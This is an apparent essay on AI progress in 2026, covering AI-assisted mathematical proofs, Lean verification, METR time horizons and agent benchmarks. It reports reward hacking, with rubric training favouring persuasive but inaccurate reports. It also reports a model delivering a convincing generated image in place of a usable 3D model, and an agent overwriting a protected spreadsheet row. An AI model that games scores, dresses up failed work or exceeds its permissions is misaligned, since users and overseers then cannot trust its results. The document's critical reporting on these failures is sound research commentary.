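On 25 November, the committee (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*) said that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof.

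Peter Woit of Columbia University denies that this settles half of the Millennium problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official problem statement, which rules out "weak-existence" unless other techniques establish further properties of the theory. He says OpenAI's proof shows exactly that kind of existence. Edward Witten, who helped write the statement, still calls the proof a "very important milestone". The theorem appears sound, and the disagreement is over how much of the original problem it answers.

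### The Riemann hypothesis and other November results

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code with a four-page note and no conventional paper. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified the proof (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance before it considers awarding its prize.

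The speed surprised people who had followed the field closely. According to Understanding AI, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Mathematicians are also still reading a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. The conjecture is, roughly, that some algebraic expressions are simple to define but impossible to compute efficiently. Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no public record of a full review by mathematicians. OpenAI added nine more papers the next day.

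David Turturian of the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to settle the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an 18-year-old problem about what quantum computers can do faster than ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, considers the proof correct but does not fully understand it, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*.

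### What a Lean certificate establishes

Lean's kernel is a small, conventional program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel applies its rules literally, whereas a language model works statistically. The kernel will reject a proof that has a gap, even if the proof sounds convincing.

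The certificate covers only the formal statement in the code. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. Lean would accept a short, valid proof, but that proof would show only that there are infinitely many odd numbers, and a person would have to notice that the definition is wrong.

To certify the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities made four checks:

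1. The statement is right. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, some of them written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted it.

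Using several separately written proof checkers protects against bugs, because they are unlikely to share the same fault. In September the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which describes a bug that made Lean accept a tiny fake proof. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since patched it.

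Few of the other results have been examined as thoroughly. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came with Lean code, but on 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the code does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The theorem probably stands either way, but the code does not verify the argument in the 166-page paper, so a mathematician who studies the paper to learn how the proof works still has to check it by hand.

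A certificate can also cover less than the headline claim. In one of its papers of 24 November, OpenAI claims that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes on the order of n^2.25 operations and that no method can be fundamentally faster. The paper's claim includes methods that use division, but the Lean proof covers only methods without it, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). In the Yang–Mills case, the weakness was in the theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim, and physicists had to find that weakness.

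A proof can also pass the check without being original. In September Anthropic published a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had already proved. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of code in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human effort to do the same, compiled the code himself. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he said we learn nothing about mathematics from the achievement.

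### Where the ideas came from

The Riemann proof is the most important case, and the best account so far is Alpöge's own. He says he steered the research while Claude proposed and developed arguments. The breakthrough came on 15 November, when they combined several existing methods with the help of an important idea from Claude, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). One of Claude's suggestions was how long to make a chain of "theta lifts", a technique for turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He admits he has only a limited grasp of some of the mathematics.

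Tao said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new link between unconnected areas. Alpöge's description sounds more like a new link, though the proof is too long and rough for anyone to be sure yet. According to 72news.ru (2026), Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told the Financial Times that the proof is largely a victory of human mathematics because it builds on structures that people created. Both views can be right, since human mathematicians also build on their predecessors' structures.

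The October paper on the zeta function is similar. It proves a new sieve, a tool for sifting whole numbers, but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Combining them evidently led to a result that specialists did not expect. The mathematician Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, said nobody had imagined that a result this strong would come without a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis.

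The model proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension by introducing an auxiliary equation. Press reports describe the equation as novel, but the judgment of specialists would be stronger evidence.

In other cases, the AI seems to have contributed more labour than ideas. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten told Mint that with ten Balabans, "this would have been done by the 1990s". In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit thinks the subject needs new ideas and sees few of them in OpenAI's material.

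The search for unusual elliptic curves is a clearer example. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how many independent families of solutions in fractions it has. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches helped push the record rank from 29 to 32. All the new curves came from a technique that Noam Elkies of Harvard pioneered in 2006. Samuel Li, one of the searchers, estimates that he and others have searched about 10 billion billion curves to find three with a rank of at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the three, sees no sign that any person or computer has a method for reaching arbitrarily high ranks.

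The November results in computer science may turn out to be the strongest evidence of new ideas, but specialists have had the papers for only a few days. Root.cz reports that several of the results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are grids of numbers with any number of dimensions. A framework that solves several old problems is closer to what Boden means by transformational creativity than a single proof is. Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP, the most famous problem in the field, might not be far off.

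People chose nearly all the questions the AI systems worked on. OpenAI selected the 4,000 problems and decided to try the Millennium problems, and Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's August theorem is a partial exception, because nobody had asked for it, though the published paper, which lists Claude as its author, credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation.

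### The dispute over unpublished work

The origin of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is disputed. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) explains that Buckmaster and Alpöge were following a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, and that they used OpenAI's chatbot as one of their tools. OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and then set its model to work on all the open ones. According to Buckmaster, the company later offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for its rival.

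Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew more about his and Alpöge's approach than it admitted. He suspects this partly because OpenAI told him that its proof adds a smooth outside force to the fluid. He and Alpöge had quietly chosen the same approach, which almost nobody else was pursuing, and he doubts that a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. He also told NPR that the agents might have found the information without anyone passing it on.

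OpenAI denies using the pair's prompts or proofs. The columnist Zeynep Tufekci, quoted in The Week's *Proof* (2026), asks whether the company could tell if it had. Buckmaster calls his own evidence circumstantial, and it does not establish that anyone copied anything.

The answer affects how much credit the model deserves for insight, because choosing the approach may have been the hardest part of the problem. If the agents had access to the pair's work, humans made that choice. If OpenAI's denial is accurate, the model found a promising approach without their help, although Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found it first.

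### What mathematicians have learned from the proofs

James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting, but for now it "doesn't teach us much". The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, simplified his own work by removing some technical difficulties. But he wasn't sure that anyone understood the proof.

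In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao argued more broadly that solving problems is only a means to wider ends. He compared open problems to lighthouses that help mathematicians explore the landscape around them. He said people often learn more from failed attempts and partial progress than from the final solution, and an automated system that goes straight to the answer may leave that landscape unexplored. He called further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" actively harmful to mathematics in the long run, according to The Indian Express.

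Others were delighted. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a person who proved the October result on the zeta function would instantly receive a Fields Medal. A researcher at Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, said the release was obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history. There is also some early evidence that people can build on these proofs. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta result led to follow-up work within days.

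Enthusiasts are judging what the models can do, while critics are mostly judging what mathematicians learn from the results. A proof can contain a new idea that nobody has yet identified. But until someone explains the proof, outsiders can't easily tell whether it contains a deep idea or is just a very long calculation.

An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had helped set up asked AI laboratories to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed much of the group's other advice on how to publish results but declined to stop the testing, Hindustan Times reports.

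### An enzyme and the limits of checking

Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. Researchers have to test a prediction about a molecule or a material by experiment, which takes time and equipment.

On 23 September Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). But *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, 2026) reports that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

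If the group is right, Claude started from the group's unpublished findings. Claude may still have added something important. Finding out would require comparing those findings with Claude's conclusions and checking which of the additional conclusions held up in the laboratory. The case resembles the Navier–Stokes dispute, except that here the scientists say they gave the model their findings themselves. This case is weak evidence that models can make discoveries in biology on their own.

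### Can models produce new insights?

Language models can do more than repeat what people have already written. Claude and Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had no accepted proof before, and independent checkers have confirmed it.

Luck in an enormous search could plausibly explain the Navier–Stokes result. If 10,000 agents had each worked alone with a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would have been about 86%. Luck is a poor explanation for the October release, where the average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Leech and colleagues price this, very roughly, at $100 to $1,000. Solving even 6% of hard open problems at that cost takes more than guessing.

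The claim that models only recombine known ideas is harder to settle. It fits much of what specialists have said so far about these proofs, including those on the zeta function and Yang–Mills theory. But recombining ideas doesn't rule out insight, since people have also solved many famous problems by finding a new link between existing methods. A stronger version of the claim is that models cannot invent a new way of thinking. The tensor framework could refute that version if specialists find that it is new and that the models devised it themselves.

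Two parts of the original criticism have held up better. People still choose almost all the important questions, and the best results come from a field where software can reject wrong answers. The enzyme case is too unclear to show that the same ability extends to subjects where checking answers is slow.

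## Why agents fail at long, loosely specified tasks

Most jobs an employer might give an agent are less clearly defined than an open problem in mathematics, and often nobody has said exactly what a good result would look like. Over a long job, small errors add up, early mistakes can lead to later ones, and details drop out of the agent's context.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the agent's chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 99.9% reliability per step, the chance is about 90%, and the number of steps the agent has a 50% chance of completing rises from about 69 to about 693. For this reason, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

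Many mistakes in real work can be fixed. A programmer who misspells a name gets an error message and corrects it. If the agent with 99% reliability notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and its chance of finishing the job is again about 90%. If it repairs only three in ten, the chance is about 50%. How long a task an agent can finish therefore depends on how well it detects mistakes as well as on how rarely it makes them.

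Mistakes are unusually easy to detect in software because faulty code often crashes or fails a test, whereas a wrong guess about what a manager wanted produces no error message. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that agents can often complete very large software engineering (SWE) tasks when checking the work is easy and takes few resources.

### How METR measures a time horizon

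METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. It introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and by January 2026 it was using 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The method works as follows:

1. Skilled people attempt a task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, or uses an estimate if it has no reliable times.
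2. An agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's results on all the tasks.

The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, and its 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

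A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes by METR's original measurements. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

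### A constant failure rate

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. Its probability of success is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of length h, it should have an 80% chance at h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h, and a 99% chance at about one-seventieth of h. Ord took the model's rough fit to METR's data as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

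Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to the prediction, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, but later models did not. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, which implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a measured value of 27 minutes. METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, which implies an 80% horizon of at least about 5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a measured value of 3 hours 6 minutes.

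Opus 4.5's two measured horizons correspond to a β of about 0.58. With that value, METR's curve and Ord's give quite different chances of success:

| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 3% | 28% |

METR's curve gives the agent a higher failure rate than Ord's model does on short tasks and a lower one on very long tasks. One explanation is that the chance of failure per minute declines as a task goes on. Perhaps an agent that misunderstands a task fails early, while one that starts well tends to continue well.

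In February 2026, Ord adopted the idea of a declining failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, crediting an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted the curve exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the timescale. A k of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a k below 1 means a declining one. Hamilton found a k of roughly 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes than the estimate from a constant rate, but still too high.

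A mixture of tasks could produce a similar gap even if the failure rate never changed within any task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half of the tasks and 20 minutes on the other half. Its 50% horizon over the whole set is about 87 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 14 minutes, a ratio of 0.16, whereas Ord's original model predicts 0.32. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any curve of METR's form with a β of 1 or less could come from such a mixture.

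Repeated attempts at the same task contain more information. If every task has a constant failure rate, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single attempt at a two-hour task. Zhao found that both attempts succeeded more often than that for five leading models in METR's older data. This is evidence against a failure rate that declines within a task. But it depends on assumptions the data can't confirm, and in the newer data the result changes with how METR obtained the human completion times.

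The curve-fitting may account for part of the gap. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. In a March note on its modelling, METR (2026) recalculated the results for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better results.

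The time a person needs for a task is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 systems and found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. If every extra minute added the same risk of failure, difficulty would rise clearly over that range.

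The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is good evidence that a model with a long 50% horizon can be unreliable on much shorter tasks. It is little help in explaining how failures build up during a task, and it doesn't provide a firm estimate of the horizon at the reliability many employers need. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's 99% horizon is only one-twentieth as long as METR's.

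### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

A time horizon is easiest to estimate when a model passes most of the short tasks and fails most of the long ones. By the spring of 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough, and none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) reported in January that 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and that it had measured human times for only 5 of those. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates, and the longest estimates in a noisy set are likely to be too high.

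A few tasks can therefore change the result substantially. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to about 7. The confidence interval for the full set ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so Mythos Preview's figure is best read as a lower bound.

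The trend in METR's time horizons is more dependable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The values also apply mainly to software and research tasks. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, partly because of the models' poor visual perception. Poor perception can make a model fail even a two-minute task, so length is only one source of difficulty.

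### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The calculation for 100 independent steps assumes that an earlier mistake doesn't change the chance of another. But an agent's mistakes stay in its context, where they can influence later steps.

Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the knowledge they needed for a long task, so the models only had to carry out the steps. The models were more likely to make a mistake when the context contained their own mistakes from earlier turns. The length of the context did not fully explain this effect, and larger models were no less prone to it. The effect weakened when models wrote out their reasoning before answering, which also let them carry out much longer tasks in a single turn.

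One plausible explanation is that pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text in a way that fits what came before. In ordinary writing, careless arithmetic is more likely to be followed by more careless arithmetic than by a flawless calculation.

Even a small effect of this kind matters over a long job. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and every mistake left in its context adds another percentage point. After 100 steps it will have made about 1.7 mistakes on average, compared with 1 if the steps were independent. After 300 steps it will have made about 19, compared with 3. Such an agent would become less reliable during a task, contrary to Ord's later view. Zhao's results are compatible with that, but they could also mean that the time a task takes people is a poor measure of its difficulty.

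Sinha and colleagues published their experiment in September 2025. Many newer models reason before they act, so the effect may be smaller in them. A harness can also reduce it by restarting the agent in a fresh context, though this may lose something useful.

### What drops out of the context

METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which every repair reveals a new problem. The agent can make sense of each new problem only if it knows what has already failed, so it needs the history of its own work. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one.

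Each round of compaction can lose part of that history. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail, the detail has about a 60% chance of surviving ten summaries. An agent that loses the record of a failed repair may spend hours trying it again.

Summaries also tend to keep conclusions and drop the evidence for them, so compaction may remove dozens of small mistakes from the context and still preserve the most damaging one as a fact. For example, if an accounts assistant wrongly decides on the first day that the ledger balances, the summary may contain only "ledger balances". The assistant can no longer see the calculation that would expose the error, so it builds the rest of the report on that conclusion.

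Even if the harness keeps a full log, the agent must realise that something is missing before it can look for it. The same is true of notes kept from one task to the next.

### When the goal is unclear

METR's time horizons reveal little about how well agents handle vague instructions, because METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours without an experienced employee's background knowledge. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes other differences from real work that METR itself lists, including that agents never have to coordinate with other agents and that mistakes have serious consequences in very few tasks. Lee adds that the goals of a real project may change while people are working on it, and that those people may disagree afterwards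 about whether the work was good.

Suppose a director asks an agent to find out why the company's margins fell and suggest what to do. The agent first has to infer what she wants. She may already suspect one supplier, or she may need an explanation for the bank by Friday. An experienced colleague would know this or ask. An agent that guesses wrong can carry out every later step correctly and still deliver a useless report.

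The agent also has to decide when to stop, since there is always another month or product line to examine. It may miss the real cause if it stops at the first plausible one, or bury the answer in detail if it never stops. It also has to judge its own work. If it has misunderstood the request, it will probably check the report against the same misunderstanding and approve it. The error correction that makes long software tasks possible then fails when the agent most needs it.

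METR has some evidence that these difficulties matter. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later research, they scored much lower when METR judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

In November 2026, METR published new results for tasks that call for more judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). One of these tasks was to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Test design is only one kind of work, but METR's staff are well qualified to judge it.

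### Training without an answer key

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is hard to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. For example, nobody can tell within an hour whether a company should have changed its supplier, and by the time the results are in, many other things will have affected its profits.

Long tasks also make the reward less informative. If an agent takes 500 steps and gets a single score at the end, you can't tell from the score which steps helped. The simplest methods give every step in a successful attempt the same credit, even the mistakes. Developers also need tasks that a program can score, so they tend to choose ones with clear instructions, which give the model little practice at asking what someone meant.

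Developers try to fill this gap with rubrics. A rubric breaks a vague idea of quality into separate criteria, and a second language model, called a grader, decides how well an answer meets each one. The reward is the weighted average

r = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of a criterion and gᵢ is the grader's mark for it, from 0 to 1. A rubric for the margins report might give four points for figures that match the ledger, three for separating higher costs from lower prices, two for naming the products responsible and one for a practical recommendation. A report with correct figures and a sensible recommendation, but nothing else, would score 0.5.

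Rubrics give partial credit, which helps when no attempt is good enough, as it did in Sun and colleagues' robot-factory puzzles. But a rubric score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality the developer wants. The rubric may omit something important, such as whether the report answers the director's question. The grader may also make mistakes, especially if it is given the report but not the ledger.

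Training can make such errors worse because it strengthens whatever raises the score. Suppose a confident summary always adds 0.1 to the grader's score, while careful checking of the ledger adds 0.1 only when it uncovers an error, which happens in one attempt in five. On average, training then rewards the confident style five times as much as the checking. As training continues, scores may rise while the reports become more persuasive but no more accurate.

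The AI research ideas impressed reviewers on paper but did less well in practice. A model trained on the reviewers' first scores would have learned partly to write proposals that look promising.

A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. Automatic scoring programs are vulnerable to this too. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for reward hacks in its agents' attempts, then has several people review the suspicious ones. When it revised its tasks in January, it changed or removed some that were easy to exploit.

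The usual penalty for drifting from a reference model can limit the damage, but it also holds back useful changes. Developers can also improve the grader, but this is difficult for the work that most needs one. In METR's November tests, for example, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so training with a model as the grader could reward bad arguments.

Experts could grade the reports themselves, but training needs many scores. Grading eight attempts at each of 10,000 tasks, at half an hour per report, would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person.

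## How well agents complete open-ended work

Testing an agent requires far fewer grades from experts than training one. In 2026, several groups gave agents whole tasks, such as producing an advertisement, an expense claim or a research paper, and judged the finished product. The agents failed most of these tests, but they succeeded on a software project so large that the engineer in charge had not expected it to work.

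### Freelance projects and office tasks

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test built from real freelance jobs. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it contains 240 projects from 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product, such as a 3D model of a ring or a one-minute animated advertisement. Human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

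The best agent completed 2.5% of projects, or six, in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had completed 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) and The Decoder give the top score as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

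Better models account for only part of the rise. The July agents also ran in stronger harnesses, in which a second agent criticised each deliverable and the first revised it. Because Fable 5's tokens cost more, it had a budget of $150 per project, while the other two had $50.

The Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's deliverables and considers none of them acceptable as finished work. For example, Fable 5's engagement ring looks convincing at first, but the prongs that hold the stone are crude. GPT-5.5 did something worse on an architecture project, where it delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a malformed 3D model without textures.

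Detecting that fake requires opening the 3D file, which current models do poorly. The center built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, but the judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, more than twice the human evaluators' scores.

Even a high score would not mean that agents could replace freelancers altogether. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, and someone has already found out what the client wants and written it down.

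*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests agents on 108 office and professional tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the reimbursement rules, matching receipts in an email account with charges on a bank statement, and finding the employee's details in an old report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change the claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is played by a language model.

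At the end of each task, software checks the state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints. A language model scores the few checkpoints that need judgement, which make up about 12% of the total score. An agent that meets 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints has a partial score of 96% but has not completed the task. Opus 4.8, the best performer in June 2026, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 54.8%.

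OpenAI later reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but that is a partial score and should be compared with 54.8%. The comparison is still uncertain if the harnesses differed. For example, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that could run text commands on the test computer, whereas most of the official baselines used only the graphical interface.

The agents could usually operate the programs, but they failed because they forgot a constraint, missed a message that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, or submitted work without checking it. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval in the team chat. The models spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from mistakes.

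On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks under 45 minutes, but none of the models compared completed a task longer than 163 minutes. But on the Remote Labor Index, success rates are flat or slightly higher on projects that took people longer, probably because its projects differ so much in kind. Agents can finish some digital art or coding projects in minutes when a person would need hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music. In *OSWorld 2.0*, in contrast, longer tasks mostly require agents to keep track of more facts.

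### Code that someone has to maintain

A program that works can still be hard to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build programs in stages, with new requirements at every stage. One program begins as a search tool for Python code. Later stages add two more languages, then more complex patterns, automatic corrections and finally another three languages. An agent that writes the first version for Python alone will have to rewrite much of it later.

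Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models on 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages. At each stage the agent sees the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not its earlier conversation or the tests. To pass, the program must satisfy all the tests for that stage and every previous one. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 14.8% of the stages. Its score was 28.1% when the researchers ignored the tests from earlier stages, and 66.8% when they counted only the main functions that the requirements spelled out. None of the models completed any problem from beginning to end.

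The code also got worse as it grew. Orlanski and colleagues measured how much of a program's complexity sits in overcomplicated functions. They gave each function f a mass:

mass(f) = C(f) × √L(f)

Here C is roughly the number of separate paths through the function and L is the number of lines in it. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a C above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a C of 20 and 100 lines, and five functions with a C of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the five small ones have a combined mass of 100, so erosion is 67%.

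The agents averaged 68%, compared with 34% for 473 human-written projects. Erosion increased during 77% of the agents' attempts and over the history of 53% of the human projects. In one program, Opus 4.7 kept adding to the main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240.

Instructing GPT-5.5 to avoid bloated code cut its average erosion from 49% to 21%, but the share of stages it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The code started out better but in most cases still deteriorated.

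The human projects are an imperfect comparison, because no person attempted the same 36 problems and one stage of a problem may add far more than an ordinary update to a project. Orlanski and colleagues also discarded draft problems that leading agents could solve in one go, so the scores are weak evidence of how often agents fail at everyday programming.

Whether code is good enough depends on who has to accept it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 code changes by AI systems, mixed with human ones, without telling them which were which. The changes were attempts at real problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that grades code automatically, and nearly all had passed its tests.

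The maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that their projects had already adopted months or years earlier. METR therefore divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have turned down roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem.

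The agents had no chance to revise their work after review, as a human contributor could have. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate may have fallen since. Automatic tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI warns that this may happen when the tests come from a real code change, because the people who wrote them had one solution in mind. METR checked 27 problems for such cases and found one.

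### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the much vaguer goal of answering a research question well enough for a leading conference. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper on the same question.

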